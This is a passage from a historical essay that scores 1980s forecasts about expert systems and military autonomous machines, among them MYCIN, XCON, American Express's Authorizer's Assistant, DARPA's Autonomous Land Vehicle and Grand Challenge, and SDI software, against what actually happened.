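| Written in Lisp | 900 | 1,100 | About 970 | 1.13 |
| Built for one kind of problem | 100 | 200 | Over 200 | Under 1 |

Harmon had also forecast sales of 70,000 small tools, which cost up to about $1,000, and said that this market had not grown as fast as he expected. Vendors met only one forecast in the table, the one for tools built for a single kind of problem, and he called the income figure for those tools very unreliable. The forecast for Lisp, a programming language that AI researchers favoured, looks more accurate than it was because in 1989 Harmon moved two products into the Lisp group that he had previously counted elsewhere. His review also gives the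 number sold as 979 instead of 970.

In the same issue, he graded the 11 predictions he had made in words and judged 8 right, 1 mostly right and 2 wrong. The wrong ones were that impressive new tools would appear for the Macintosh and that a tool named Nexpert Object would dominate the workstation market. The successes included predictions of "several" new tools for particular problems, interest in neural networks but few commercial uses, and a sales battle between two named mainframe vendors.

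Harmon marked some of his predictions generously. He had predicted that the makers of Lisp computers and general-purpose Lisp tools would "all but disappear" in 1989. He marked this as right because one manufacturer was shifting to software and another was keeping a low profile, although by his own count sales of Lisp tools had risen slightly. He had also predicted that the overall market would grow slowly, and he marked this as right too, though he said the market had grown a little faster than he expected. His unit forecasts had mainframe tools more than doubling and mid-sized tools rising from 4,500, his estimate for 1988 at the time, to 7,000. This makes it unclear what he would have counted as fast growth. A strict marker would reject the Lisp prediction and not score the one about slow growth, leaving 6 right out of 11.

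The vague predictions succeeded partly because Harmon could decide afterwards what they meant. He admitted that they had been "pretty general and rather conservative". The numerical forecasts did worse, but they are more informative because a reader can work out why they failed, which isn't possible with a forecast like "The market will grow slowly". Harmon's original figure of 4,500 mid-sized tools for 1988 had wrongly included European sales, and he later cut it to 3,500. He had expected growth of 56%, which would have taken the corrected figure to about 5,400. His forecast missed by 2,500 tools, so about 1,600 of the error came from the wrong starting figure and only about 900 from expecting too much growth.

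For mainframe tools, Harmon reused the figure that had been missed, predicting that sales would "easily" reach 400 in 1990. He also tried to be more specific than the year before, predicting that the vendor Aion would have sales of over $30 million and that by the end of the year almost everyone would say "knowledge-based systems" instead of "expert systems". By December he had renamed his own newsletter *Intelligent Software Strategies*, but it still carried articles about "the expert systems market".

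Harmon's best-known sentence from that issue is "the AI winter is over". An AI winter is a period when funding for the field and interest in it decline. Harmon meant that the weaker vendors had failed or were failing, and that those with successful products were about to have some prosperous years. He expected 1991 and 1992 to be even better than 1990. Johnson, Hewett and colleagues, writing for Ovum in 1988 after a terrible period for the industry, had also forecast growth of over 30% a year well into the 1990s.

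The Commerce Department's figures allow a rough test. If the vendors' product income in Harmon's table had grown by 30% a year from 1988, it would have reached about $250 million by 1993. North American vendors of *all* kinds of AI collected slightly over $200 million that year. If expert systems made up half of that, vendors' income from them had risen by only about a quarter since 1989. Some vendors may have prospered, but the forecast of rapid growth for the industry looks wrong. Tech Monitor, a trade publication, later described the marginal role of knowledge-based systems in mainstream data processing as one of the industry's biggest disappointments of the 1980s. The same article reported a new forecast that the market for their successors, neural networks and fuzzy logic, would grow from just over $300 million in 1991 to nearly $10 billion in 1998. That is almost 65% a year, slightly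 more than International Resource Development had forecast for AI in 1983.

### The cautious forecasters

The main conclusion of Butler Cox's 1983 report was that expert systems would not revolutionise data processing during the next five years. Butler Cox declared this prediction correct in October 1987, 11 months before the deadline, and it remained correct at the deadline. Harmon wrote in early 1990 that most corporate computing departments were still sceptical. The forecast was fairly easy, though, since "revolutionise" is a high standard that few technologies meet in five years.

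The details of Butler Cox's forecast are a better test of its accuracy. Butler Cox named seven improvements that expert systems needed before they could spread, including better ways to acquire knowledge, represent it and handle uncertainty. It considered only cheaper hardware virtually certain, and hardware did get cheaper. It also estimated that a typical system would cost at least half a million dollars to develop, and probably a million or more. Four years later, it reported that some shells cost a few hundred or a few thousand dollars and ran on a microcomputer. Its estimate had been right for large systems, but it had not foreseen how many small ones people would build.

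Butler Cox began to change its view before the five years were up. The Butler Cox Foundation (1986) described its earlier report as "somewhat cautious" and agreed with American scholars that all major companies should now be involved with expert systems. In its 1987 report, the foundation told members there was "no doubt" the technology was ready and that a limited "window of opportunity" had opened. The management summary (1987) conceded that there were still only a few successful large-scale applications, but cited many small ones with genuine benefits.

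The evidence for this reversal was mixed. Of the 104 members who answered a questionnaire, only 13% had a system in operation, though 62% had one in development or on trial. Suppliers claimed 4,400 applications of their products, but two suppliers accounted for 3,500 of those, and only 20 of the 80 suppliers surveyed replied. Butler Cox also reported that nearly a third of the applications had at least 5,000 rules or the equivalent. This is hard to reconcile with a lecture that same year in which Alan Bundy said a typical British commercial system had fewer than 100.

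The 1987 report also recorded a general expectation that European organisations would spend five to ten times as much on expert-system products by 1992. Estimates of their 1986 spending ranged from $80 million to $160 million, so the forecast implied at least $400 million. By the Commerce Department's figures, all AI outside North America came to only about $300 million in 1993, so even the low end of the forecast was probably too high.

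Butler Cox also reported contrary opinions. It cited a December 1986 *New Scientist* article, headlined "Expert systems: the bubble bursts", in which an American supplier expected an "AI winter", and noted that Brian Oakley, the head of Britain's Alvey programme, had lowered his predictions for the market in 1990. These pessimists were right about the vendors, several of which went out of business in 1987 and 1988, by Harmon's account. But Harmon also found that the companies *using* expert systems grew steadily more confident over the same years. Butler Cox's advice to start using the technology could therefore have been sound for a bank or a factory, even though the growth forecasts it passed on were far too high.

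*Expert Systems: Perils and Promise* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) can't be scored as a hit or a miss, because it judges the state of the art in 1986 and doesn't predict an event or give a date. The three Xerox researchers blamed the flamboyant terms "artificial intelligence" and "expert systems" for feeding unrealistic expectations, compared those expectations with case studies of actual projects, and proposed guidelines for choosing suitable applications. In the scheme of Armstrong and colleagues, their judgement belongs with the statements about problems in a field. The sales record supports what they said about expectations, but it doesn't show whether projects that followed their guidelines did better than others.

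The *Los Angeles Times* gave what was arguably the most accurate warning when it printed DM Data's figures in 1986. It called the projections beyond that year "a good deal more speculative" and reported signs that the market was already cooling. It added that long-range projections for many other promising high-tech products had proved much too optimistic. This argument takes what Armstrong and colleagues call the outside view, so it did not depend on settling what expert systems could do.

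## Expert systems: what was put to use and what people still did

Sales figures include tools that buyers never used. To find out what companies did use, researchers telephoned the owners of early systems, visited firms and searched the published literature. Their totals differed widely, mainly because they looked in different places.

### How many systems were in use

The best evidence on how long expert systems stayed in use comes from a telephone survey in *Early Expert-Systems* (Gill, 1995). Gill located an important subset of the commercial systems listed in a 1987 catalogue and collected details about each one. Between 1987 and 1992, most of them fell into disuse or their owners abandoned them, while about a third continued to thrive. The main causes of disuse were managerial, rather than missed technical or economic targets: users did not accept the system, the developers left, the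 move from development to maintenance went badly, or the firm's priorities changed.

The true share of survivors could be higher or lower than a third. The catalogue stopped at 1987 and listed systems that companies were happy to publicise, so it missed the ones they kept secret. Systems that everyone has forgotten are also hard to trace by telephone, which would make survivors look more common than they were. The survival rate is hard to judge without knowing how many ordinary business programs of the same age disappeared in those five years. If half of those did, a rate of one third would reflect less badly on expert systems.

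*A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* found published records of 440 systems in use. Of the papers it drew on, 97% had appeared since 1986, so forecasters in the early 1980s had very few published examples. It reported that many systems had cut tasks from days to hours, minutes or seconds, and that they had become "indispensable tools for effective management". But people seldom publish a paper about a failure, or a follow-up when a system they praised falls out of use. If Gill's survival rate applied to the 440, only about 150 would have been thriving five years later.

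In early 1990, Harmon gave a much larger estimate in Cutter Information Corp.'s newsletter. He put the number of working systems at several hundred mid-sized to large ones with strategic uses, plus several thousand smaller ones for modest jobs such as supporting help desks and troubleshooting equipment. If he was right, perhaps one working system in ten was ever described in print. Manufacturers accounted for 34% of the use, defence and other government agencies for 24% and finance for 18%, though he warned that his sample was small. By his account, the first large expert system that many people could use at once appeared only in 1989. His sources would have missed systems that firms wrote without buying a tool, and some were vendors, who had a reason to count generously. The estimate is also imprecise, since "several thousand" could mean 3,000 or 8,000.

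D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins, in *Expert systems in UK business*, gave up on national figures and interviewed people at firms they expected to be interesting. They approached ten companies that used expert systems and five that supplied services, and visited all but one. They left out banks, which they thought were not yet ready to talk. Even in this hand-picked group, the most experienced teams had only 8 to 12 applications in operation, and apart from suppliers, only giant corporations had such teams. A slightly larger group had two to five applications, and some well-known companies had yet to deliver any. A typical application had taken three months to two years of one person's work.

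The choice of firms exaggerates British experience with expert systems. The interviews may also make the applications seem simpler than they were, because people were freer to talk about their simplest ones. D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins expected the national count to rise sharply within a year. *The use of expert systems in business transformation*, a later survey of British organisations, found that they used the technology very little and often for routine work.

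Secrecy affects all of these sources. *Advanced Information Systems*, a course text, called an accurate count impossible, partly because many industrial systems were highly proprietary. In *American Express Authorizer's Assistant* (Hernandez, 2001), the president of the software company MindBox complained that satisfied customers refused to let him issue press releases because they didn't want competitors to copy them. He was selling expert systems, so he had an incentive to cite successes that nobody could check. Still, D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins independently found that firms became more secretive as a project came closer to giving them a competitive advantage. The published record therefore probably leaves out some of the best systems as well as many of the worst.

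### Four systems and the people around them

Finding out how much work people still did requires looking at systems one at a time.

MYCIN, a Stanford program that recommended treatments for infections, was designed only to advise. Victor Yu and colleagues reported a test of it in the medical journal *JAMA* in 1979. For ten cases of meningitis, they collected proposed treatments from MYCIN, five Stanford specialists and three less experienced people, along with the treatment each patient had actually received. Eight specialists from other institutions judged the treatments without knowing which came from the program. They rated MYCIN's treatments acceptable 65% of the time, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for each of the five Stanford specialists.

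This was good evidence of capability, though ten cases of one disease is a narrow test, and the specialists' low marks suggest that experts often disagreed about treatment. But MYCIN never entered routine care. A doctor had to answer a long series of typed questions, many about facts already in the patient's notes, to get advice on a small group of infections. According to *Advanced Information Systems*, MYCIN worked well when its rules were complete and correct, but the rules were difficult to set up, and a doctor who suspected a mistake had trouble finding the rule responsible. The developers added another expert system, TEIRESIAS, to explain MYCIN's decisions and help doctors correct the rules. Even if a hospital had adopted MYCIN, a doctor would still have decided on every prescription.

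DEC used R1, which it called XCON, in its daily work. Orders for DEC's VAX computers listed components that might not work together. Technical editors checked the orders for combinations that would fail and wrote assembly instructions, but they had become a bottleneck, and attempts to write a conventional program for the job had failed. XCON turned a customer's requirements into a specification for the whole computer. It went into use in 1980 with about 750 rules and eventually had about 2,500. According to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, XCON had processed 80,000 orders by 1986, with an accuracy of 95% to 98%, and was saving DEC an estimated $25 million a year. The savings estimate presumably came from DEC, which had a reason to publicise a success because it also sold computers to companies developing expert systems.

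If that accuracy held throughout, between 1,600 and 4,000 of the 80,000 specifications contained a mistake that people had to deal with. DEC's technicians assembled the computers, so they were well placed to notice a missing cable before the customer did. "Supervised" fits XCON best, because it chose the components but someone worked from each specification and could correct it. If editors also approved each specification before assembly began, XCON was closer to "advisory".

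People also had to rewrite the rules to keep them up to date, which Middlesex University describes as expensive. *Expert systems for configuration at Digital*, DEC's account, cites papers such as "Taming of R1" and "Coping with the problems of a very large rulebase". Some of the work had moved from reading orders to maintaining the program that read them, much as Simon expected in 1960.

American Express attracted a bolder prediction. In Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work*, the magazine announced that a new system at the company contained the "cloned expertise" of its specialists and that, for the first time, a computer would decide whether to approve an unusual purchase, such as a $5,000 rug. The system was the Authorizer's Assistant. Dzierzanowski, Hestenes and Lawson (1992), in *The Credit Assistant*, explain how it fitted into the company's operations:

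1. A shop asked for approval of a charge, and the main credit authorisation system processed the request.
2. If that system could not settle the request, it referred it to the Authorizer's Assistant.
3. The Authorizer's Assistant settled some of these charges automatically.
4. It sent the rest to a human authorizer, with advice and a recommendation.

So the same program settled some charges by itself, within limits, and gave only advice on others. *Time* was right about the charges the program settled by itself. But Hernandez notes that the program handled only the small percentage of requests that required human attention, so most of the company's automatic approvals did not depend on an expert system.

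*AI at AmEx*, a Dr. Dobb's column, claimed that the Authorizer's Assistant did "the work of 700 authorizers". The number may be right, but checking it would require knowing how many authorizers the company employed before and after adopting the system, and how much card use grew in between. Even if it is right, 700 people didn't necessarily lose their jobs, since the company may have avoided hiring more as business grew.

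Marilyn Stark, the American Express director in charge of the program, told Hernandez in 2001 that it had run around the clock since late 1988 and that the original set of rules was still in use. Dzierzanowski and colleagues date its use throughout the United States to November 1989. The core had over 3,000 rules and the whole system about 35,000. MindBox's president said that five people maintained it and that most organisations would assign 30 or 40 to a comparable system.

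American Express had also failed with an expert system. Dr. Dobb's describes K:Base, a 1984 project to get good exchange rates on international transfers, which the company abandoned amid accusations that the vendor had promised too much. The company expected about half the projects from its technology fund to fail. Judging expert systems by the Authorizer's Assistant alone would introduce selection bias.

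Its successor, the Credit Assistant, helped analysts review accounts that looked risky. Analysts had previously needed an average of 22 computer transactions to resolve a case. The Credit Assistant gathered and summarised the information in one transaction, then recommended an action, from looking again in a few weeks to cancelling the card. It also had a control panel that let managers authorise the program to resolve certain cases without a person when the workload was unexpectedly high. This gave the program more autonomy without changing its capability, which fits Feng and colleagues' view of autonomy as a design decision.

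The clearest case of unattended work comes from the drug company Eli Lilly, which used an expert system to monitor its fermentation tanks. Gaines (2000), in *Knowledge Science and Technology*, quotes an account by the company's engineers. A specialist named Phil, who had been checking the tank data himself, compared the program's conclusions with his own for a few weeks. Once he was satisfied that they agreed, he let the program take over that part of his job, which freed 40 hours of his time a month, about a quarter of a full-time job. The program paged Phil or an assistant whenever it found a problem or could not reach a firm conclusion about a tank.

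Lilly's program monitored for trouble unattended, within limits. When it detected a problem, it paged someone, who decided what to do about the tank. Phil took early retirement in 1993, and many of the plant's other experienced fermentation staff also retired. The program could preserve some of what they knew, but someone still had to respond to its pages, presumably with less experience than Phil.

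### Why few went beyond advice

Unusual cases often depended on a fact that no rule mentioned. The Authorizer's Assistant could not draw any conclusion from the name of the shop or restaurant where a customer was using a card, or make allowances for a customer who explained that it was winter and his wife had just had a premature baby. A human authorizer would understand the situation immediately, which is a good reason to send difficult charges to a person.

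The rules could also be doubtful. D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins found that part of a program might reflect only what one expert said he did, provided other specialists found his rules plausible. Some software could produce rules automatically from examples, but D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins insisted that people should always check the results. They thought no business application contained anything remotely like human reasoning, and they called it "totally mistaken" to suggest that current applications could or should reflect human qualities such as intelligence.

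Engineers at Nokia met the same limits when they tried to automate design. In *What makes expert systems survive over 10 years*, Nurminen, Karonen and Hätönen (2002) review eight systems they had helped develop, most of them for engineering work. One, CabCon, designed cables to a customer's requirements. Its rules could not produce enough different structures, and it had no graphical interface, so engineers found its unsatisfactory designs awkward to correct by hand. CabCon stayed in limited, mostly experimental use until 1996. Another was supposed to design radio circuits using rules from experienced engineers, but designers kept changing their goals and constraints as they worked. Its graphical interface was still in use in 2002, long after its developers had given up on automatic design. These eight systems had lasted unusually well, so the average project probably had more trouble.

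Some expert systems shifted routine work from specialists to other staff. KMWorld's *Getting answers to questions* gives a later example from Cytec, which sold chemicals for processing mined metals. Choosing the right chemicals required a detailed analysis by one of a few specialists. With an expert system, less specialised staff could do the screening and call an expert only for a case that nobody had foreseen, but the company still needed a person to use the system.

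Upkeep was another obstacle, though observers disagreed about how serious it was. MATIAS, a Nokia system for analysing farm loans at a Finnish bank, had a few thousand rules and was hard to check and maintain. The circuit-design system was relatively easy to prototype, but updating its rules became a problem. D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins, however, judged expert systems far less burdensome to maintain than large programs in COBOL, the usual business programming language. They had seen mostly small applications, which may explain the difference. A small team at American Express maintained a huge set of rules, but the original rules remained in use for years, whereas DEC had to update its rules as its products changed.

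Out-of-date rules are more dangerous in an unattended system than in an advisory one. If a bank changes its lending policy and nobody updates the program, an experienced loan officer can ignore a strange recommendation, but a program working alone would repeat the mistake on every application until someone noticed. Accurate maintenance therefore becomes more important as human checking decreases. D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins made the related point that releasing a program to hundreds of distant sites is a far greater responsibility than giving it to the expert's close colleagues.

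Liability gave companies another reason to keep a person involved. According to Nurminen and colleagues, one important issue in Gill's study was recognising a system's legal implications. American Express had to follow debt-collection laws that differed by state, so a procedure that was legal in Minnesota might be illegal in Maine. The Credit Assistant kept track of these laws for the analyst, who still dealt with the customer. The US Food and Drug Administration also took an interest in whether a competent person stood between a medical program and the patient. The evidence that liability kept systems advisory is weaker than the evidence about upkeep, because a firm could have several reasons for wanting a person to decide.

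Finally, an advisory system needs a user who wants its advice. *Expert Systems Usage* (Gill, 1996) found that long-term use was significantly related to how a system changed its users' tasks. This agreed with job design research on how features of a job, such as variety and control, affect motivation. Nokia's project-planning tool, for example, could schedule tasks automatically to finish a project as early as possible, but users mostly moved the tasks by hand because that gave them more flexibility.

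The Authorizer's Assistant and the Lilly monitor were less exposed to this problem because they kept some cases from reaching people at all. Authorizers could ignore a recommendation, but they had no chance to overrule the system on charges they never saw. This may partly explain why the Authorizer's Assistant lasted so long, though one or two successful systems are weak evidence.

Gill's conclusion that the causes were mostly managerial shows that many good advisory systems fell out of use through neglect. Defenders of expert systems sometimes take comfort in this, since it seems to mean that the technology worked. But most of the systems were built to advise someone, and a program can meet every technical target for an adviser and still be far too unreliable to work alone. The finding doesn't show how many of them could have worked without a person.

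### Did expert systems vanish into ordinary software?

Gaines offers a more optimistic explanation for the technology's apparent decline. He credits the AI pioneer Donald Michie with noticing that people consider a problem to require artificial intelligence only until someone solves it. Once they can see how the solution works, they regard it as ordinary software. Gaines calls this the *Michie effect*. By this argument, counts of "expert systems" in the 1990s were bound to be low because the successful ones were no longer called that. For example, an insurer's website that refuses to quote for drivers under 21 is following an if-then rule, but few customers would think of it as AI.

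There is good evidence that some of this happened. Neuron Data, which made the Nexpert tool that Harmon had expected to dominate its market, became Blaze Software and used Nexpert's technology to support "business rules", which are conditions and policies that managers can state separately from the rest of a company's software. Teknowledge held patents related to such applications, and SAP, a much larger software company, was contesting those patents in court. *If It Works, It's Not AI* (Phillips, 1999) reports that industry veterans no longer called a program artificial intelligence once it succeeded.

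However, Phillips also gives more ordinary reasons for the vendors' troubles. They sold products that didn't work with their customers' computers, and tools that customers lacked the expertise to use. Some survived by selling something else. IntelliCorp moved from expert systems to object-oriented programming, a general way of organising software, which suited its product better, according to Software Memories. A vendor that changes its business may keep some of its old technology, but the change alone isn't evidence that expert systems succeeded.

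The Michie effect is also too flexible a defence, because if every useful program might be a former expert system, no failure could count against the forecasts. A fairer test would count only products with a traceable connection to expert systems, as Blaze Software's had. Even then, whether such products are expert systems is disputed. Gaines cites the founder of a business-rules company, who emphasised that business rules are *not* expert systems but a way for managers to specify what their software should do. Gaines had co-founded a series of workshops on acquiring knowledge for expert systems, so he was not a neutral judge of whether the influence of expert systems was "a sign of achievement not failure".

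But he distinguished the Michie effect from cases in which other technology solved the problem. Deep Blue beat Kasparov mainly through fast search on special hardware, with little insight into how people play. Hayes-Roth had argued in 1983 that companies would turn to expert systems when they couldn't recruit or keep enough skilled staff. By 2000 companies could also train people through online courses and reach human experts elsewhere through the web. Both met some of the demand for expertise without making machines more autonomous.

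The absorbed rules do make many decisions without people. A rules engine can refuse a discount with nobody watching, which is unattended work within limits. But this is a very low standard for confirming a forecast of autonomy. Payroll programs were calculating wages without supervision before anyone sold an expert system, so a forecaster deserves no credit for predicting that computers would do this kind of work.

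The expert-system forecasts were interesting because they claimed that programs would apply the judgement of specialists. Many business rules come instead from procedures manuals, tax codes or building regulations, for which people have already made the difficult decisions. Most of the knowledge in MATIAS also came from existing documents about loan policies and regulations. Gaines notes that business rules can also include sales and financial expertise that companies don't normally put in manuals. Still, the reliance on written rules limits what the Michie effect can prove. The spread of rules engines supports the forecast that expert-system methods would be useful, and a modest forecast that programs would handle routine decisions unattended, but it is little evidence that programs would take over from the experts.

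### Scoring the forecasts

The table below covers the forecasts from the previous section and those by *Time* and by D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins. "Hit" means that events met a reasonable reading of the forecast by its due date, if it had one. The table gives the degree of autonomy that each forecaster predicted.

| Forecast | Degree of autonomy | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs can match specialists at narrow tasks | None stated; concerns capability | MYCIN did so on ten cases of meningitis, and XCON configured computers with 95% to 98% accuracy | Hit, in a few fields |
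| Programs will be useful for advice, such as fault diagnosis (Butler Cox, 1983) | Advisory | Several thousand small systems were at work by early 1990, but most of those in Gill's study did not last | Hit, though often short-lived |
| Expert systems will not revolutionise data processing within five years (Butler Cox, 1983) | None stated | They had not done so by 1988 | Hit |
| A computer will decide on unusual credit-card charges (Time) | Unattended within limits | The Authorizer's Assistant settled some and sent the rest to people | Partly right |
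| Systems will apply human expertise autonomously (Hayes-Roth, early 1980s) | At least unattended within limits | A few did, including Lilly's monitor, but the forecast had no task, setting or date | Cannot be scored |
| British applications will increase sharply within a year (D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins) | Mostly advisory | A later survey found very little use, but did not count applications for that year | Doubtful |
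| Revenue from all AI will reach $8 billion in 1993 (International Resource Development, 1983) | None stated | It reached about $900 million | Miss, by a factor of nine |

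## Military programmes that promised autonomous machines

In 1983, while analysts were forecasting sales of expert systems, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, published *Strategic Computing*, a plan that put dates and figures on what machines would do. The programme would cost about $600 million in its first five years. DARPA expected that within a decade a new generation of computers would let machines perform complex tasks "with little human intervention, or even with complete autonomy". It chose three applications to demonstrate this: a vehicle that would drive itself across country, an electronic assistant for combat pilots, and a system to help naval commanders plan battles.

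*Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) is a history of the programme. DARPA commissioned the book but later withdrew its funding, because a new office director thought a favourable history would look like a whitewash and a critical one would help the agency's enemies. Roland and Shiman never got full access to DARPA's files and found better documents in former employees' garages and attics. Good Science Project, a group that studies how governments fund research, quotes the book at length in an account of the three applications.

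### The Autonomous Land Vehicle

The 1983 plan described a reconnaissance vehicle that would choose its own route, cross up to 50 km of open country at speeds of up to 60 km/h, identify targets and report back. That is at least unattended work within limits. DARPA set intermediate targets on the way to it. The National Research Council's *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002) gives their speeds and terrain, though no distances, and describes what the vehicle did:

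| Year | Planned terrain | Planned speed | Demonstrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Roads | Up to 10 km/h | 1 km of road at an average of 3 km/h |
| 1986 | Roads with fixed obstacles about 100 metres apart | No separate figure | 4 km of road at 10 km/h |
| 1987 | Open country | Up to 5 km/h | Several kilometres of open country at 3.5 to 5 km/h, in trials that ran into 1988; on roads, a top speed of 20 km/h while avoiding obstacles |
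| 1989 | Open country | Up to 10 km/h | Nothing, because DARPA had cancelled the project |
| 1990 | Roads | Up to 80 km/h | Nothing, for the same reason |

Accounts of the early years differ. According to Good Science Project, the vehicle passed a test in November 1985 on a course with a set speed of 10 km/h and a lower limit for one sharp bend, and in 1986 it was already driving at 20 km/h on a 10 km track. On either account, it stayed fairly close to schedule until 1987. The remaining targets required it to double its speed in open country and quadruple it on roads. The early targets were also easy to meet because they were worded as "up to" a given speed, so a vehicle travelling at 3 km/h would meet a target of "up to 10 km/h".

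The vehicle's sensors limited its speed. Its laser scanner could measure distances up to 20 metres ahead, twice a second. At 5 km/h the vehicle took about 14 seconds to cover 20 metres, which left time to process the scans and plan a way round an obstacle. At the planned 60 km/h it would have covered that distance in 1.2 seconds, which was enough time for two scans but left very little time to brake.

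The vehicle also had trouble interpreting what it detected. In open country it could reliably find only obstacles at least two or three feet high. The scanner could make a bush look solid even when the vehicle could have pushed through it, and ditches were a major problem. On roads, engineers had to tune the software by hand for different surfaces, and a change in light or a few shadows could make the vehicle behave differently from one day to the next. DARPA had estimated in 1983 that the vision system would need 10 to 100 billion instructions per second. By the end of the project, computers of the kind it used ran at about 100 million.

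For the speed demonstrations, the team chose cross-country routes with no obstacles too small for the vehicle to detect, and the National Research Council warns that the results don't indicate how it would have performed on unknown ground. Even on the chosen routes, the vehicle completed only about 75% of its runs. A person in a pickup truck drove the course at 10 km/h, the speed planned for the vehicle in 1989.

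The schedule of demonstrations made such tailoring worse. Martin Marietta, the contractor, might start preparing for a demonstration six months ahead, and once ran 400 tests in two months. For one demonstration it used obstacle-avoidance software that worked on the chosen road but failed in a car park. Takeo Kanade, a vision researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, complained that Martin Marietta was looking for existing techniques to get through the next demonstration instead of integrating new research. After a review in late 1987, DARPA quietly dropped the milestones. The Army, the intended customer, had shown little interest, and one officer objected that the vehicle was huge, slow and painted white. DARPA cancelled the project in April 1988.

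Other vehicles did reach the speed planned for 1990. ALVINN, a Carnegie Mellon program that learned to steer by observing a human driver, drove a vehicle at more than 80 km/h on roads in 1991, one year late (a lateness ratio of 1.1). A German team at the Bundeswehr University in Munich had reached 100 km/h on the autobahn before 1990, but its vehicle did not try to detect obstacles. The target was therefore met if any vehicle counts and it does not have to avoid obstacles. ALVINN missed it narrowly, and the vehicle DARPA had in mind missed it clearly.

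### Advice for pilots and admirals

DARPA promised much less autonomy in the cockpit. The plan described the Pilot's Associate as "not replacing but complementing the pilot". The system would monitor the aircraft, suggest tactics and respond to spoken commands. It would act by itself only in ways the pilot had arranged beforehand, such as adjusting the controls after damage to a wing.

In March 1988 Lockheed demonstrated a version in a simulated cockpit. The program diagnosed a stuck fuel valve, drew up a new mission plan, advised the pilot on evasive action and released flares. It needed 180 minutes to process 30 minutes of flight, but this didn't worry its sponsors, who expected much faster computers within a few years. The Air Force hoped to have the system flying missions in about three years.

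The faster computers arrived more or less on time, but the Pilot's Associate never entered service. It combined several expert systems, which sometimes gave the pilot conflicting advice. Lockheed developed a way to infer what the pilot was trying to do, which made the advice more consistent, but the software still could not recognise certain manoeuvres and predict where they would lead. In 1991 the Air Force's chief engineer and programme manager wrote that the project had "often needed nonexistent technology". The system had reached its promised degree of autonomy only in simulation.

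The naval battle-management system was advisory too. The plan was for it to display the battle area, suggest what the enemy intended, propose courses of action and estimate their results. The commander would choose a course of action, and the system would write and distribute the orders. The Navy set up a test room near the Pacific Fleet's headquarters at Pearl Harbor and gave it the same data as the headquarters, but isolated it so that mistakes could not affect real operations. Officers tried the programs there and told the developers what to change.

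The first expert system arrived in June 1986. Good Science Project reports that by 1987 it had cut some tasks from 15 hours to as little as 90 minutes, and that the Navy was using it to help monitor ships in the Pacific. A related system went to sea in 1986, before it could run in real time. Of the three applications, only the Navy's was deployed, and it remained advisory.

The Navy's project was clearly easier because it promised only advice, but that can't fully explain why it succeeded. The Pilot's Associate was also mostly advisory, and it failed. The naval system had hours to produce an answer in a quiet room, whereas a pilot needs one in seconds. The Navy also wanted its system and helped pay for it. The Army never asked for a robotic vehicle, so even a better one might have gone unused.

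### A third of combat vehicles by 2015

Congress set a much larger target in the defence authorisation act for 2001, which called for one third of the armed forces' operational ground combat vehicles to be unmanned by 2015. The text, which DARPA's *Grand Challenge 2004 Final Report* (2004) quotes, refers to "unmanned remotely controlled technology". A tank that a soldier drives by radio would meet this wording without any autonomy. DARPA nevertheless cited the goal as a reason to develop vehicles that drove themselves.

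The armed forces came nowhere near one third on either reading. A year before the deadline, DARPA (2014) cited two projects for the Marine Corps as examples of military progress, and one of them was still developing its technology. Congress had set a goal rather than made a forecast, so missing it doesn't show that anyone had expected the military to succeed.

DARPA responded to the goal with a race, offering $1 million to the team whose vehicle drove itself fastest across 142 miles of the Mojave Desert, in under ten hours. Fifteen teams qualified for the race on 13 March 2004, but two withdrew before the start and none of the rest finished. The vehicle that went farthest, from Carnegie Mellon's Red Team, got stuck on a bank of earth after 7.4 miles, about 5% of the course. A rock the size of a football stopped another. One vehicle became tangled in wire, one turned over at its first right-angle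 bend, and several failed in the starting area.

DARPA held the race again in October 2005, on a 132-mile course and with a prize of $2 million. According to DARPA (2006), five of the 23 finalists completed the course, and 21 went further than the best vehicle of the previous year. Stanford University's car, Stanley, won in 6 hours 53 minutes at an average of 19.1 mph. The fifth finisher, a large truck called TerraMax, averaged 10.2 mph and took nearly 13 hours, so only four vehicles finished within DARPA's time limit for the prize.

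Stanley's run was over four times as long as the 50 km in the 1983 plan, but Stanley followed a prescribed route over roads, trails and a dry lake bed, did no reconnaissance, and averaged 31 km/h. A lenient checker might still accept it as the vehicle that DARPA had expected within ten years, which would give a lateness ratio of 2.2. Its degree of autonomy is also debatable. Nobody could steer it, either from aboard or remotely, so in that respect it was unattended within limits. However, a DARPA crew drove behind each vehicle with an emergency stop switch, as a supervisor might.

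In 2007 six of 11 teams finished a third race, through a mock city with moving traffic, and commercial developers took up the work on roads. Driving fast across open country was still a research problem in the 2020s. *DARPA Envisions Commercial Uses for Autonomous Off-Road Vehicles*, an article from the military electronics association AFCEA, describes RACER, a DARPA programme to help robotic vehicles keep up with crewed ones off road. About halfway through the programme, DARPA was talking to the Army and Marine Corps about making the technology part of a programme of record, which has a regular place in the defence budget. Such talks are a step towards deployment, but DARPA had also intended to hand its vehicle to the Army 40 years earlier.

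### Software for missile defence

The Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme that President Reagan launched in 1983, would have left much more to machines. Its goal was a shield against Soviet nuclear missiles in which sensors would detect a launch, computers would distinguish warheads from decoys and assign targets, and interceptors would destroy them. Missiles are easiest to see during their first four or five minutes of flight. DARPA concluded in its 1983 plan that such a defence would probably have to rely almost completely on automated systems. A commander might give the order to open fire, but the system would then have to operate largely unattended.

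In 1985 the computer scientist David Parnas argued in *American Scientist* that nobody could trust the software for a missile defence without realistic testing, which was impossible. *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* (1989), a reply to Parnas and other critics from the Heritage Foundation, a think tank, summarises their case. Estimates of the software's length ran as high as 100 million lines, twice the length of the software for the American long-distance telephone network. Programs of that size contain mistakes, and engineers make them dependable by correcting what goes wrong over years of use. A missile defence would first meet real conditions in a nuclear war, with explosions, jamming and tricks that its designers had not foreseen, and there would be no time to fix the software.

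DARPA's plan describes a then-recent conflict in which aircraft approached a computerised radar in groups of four and then split up in four directions. The radar kept pointing at the middle of the group until it had lost all four. Correcting the software took several days, even with a crash programme. DARPA used this example to argue that the military needed more adaptable computers. It also supports Parnas's argument, because the designers had not thought of the tactic and so could not have tested for it.

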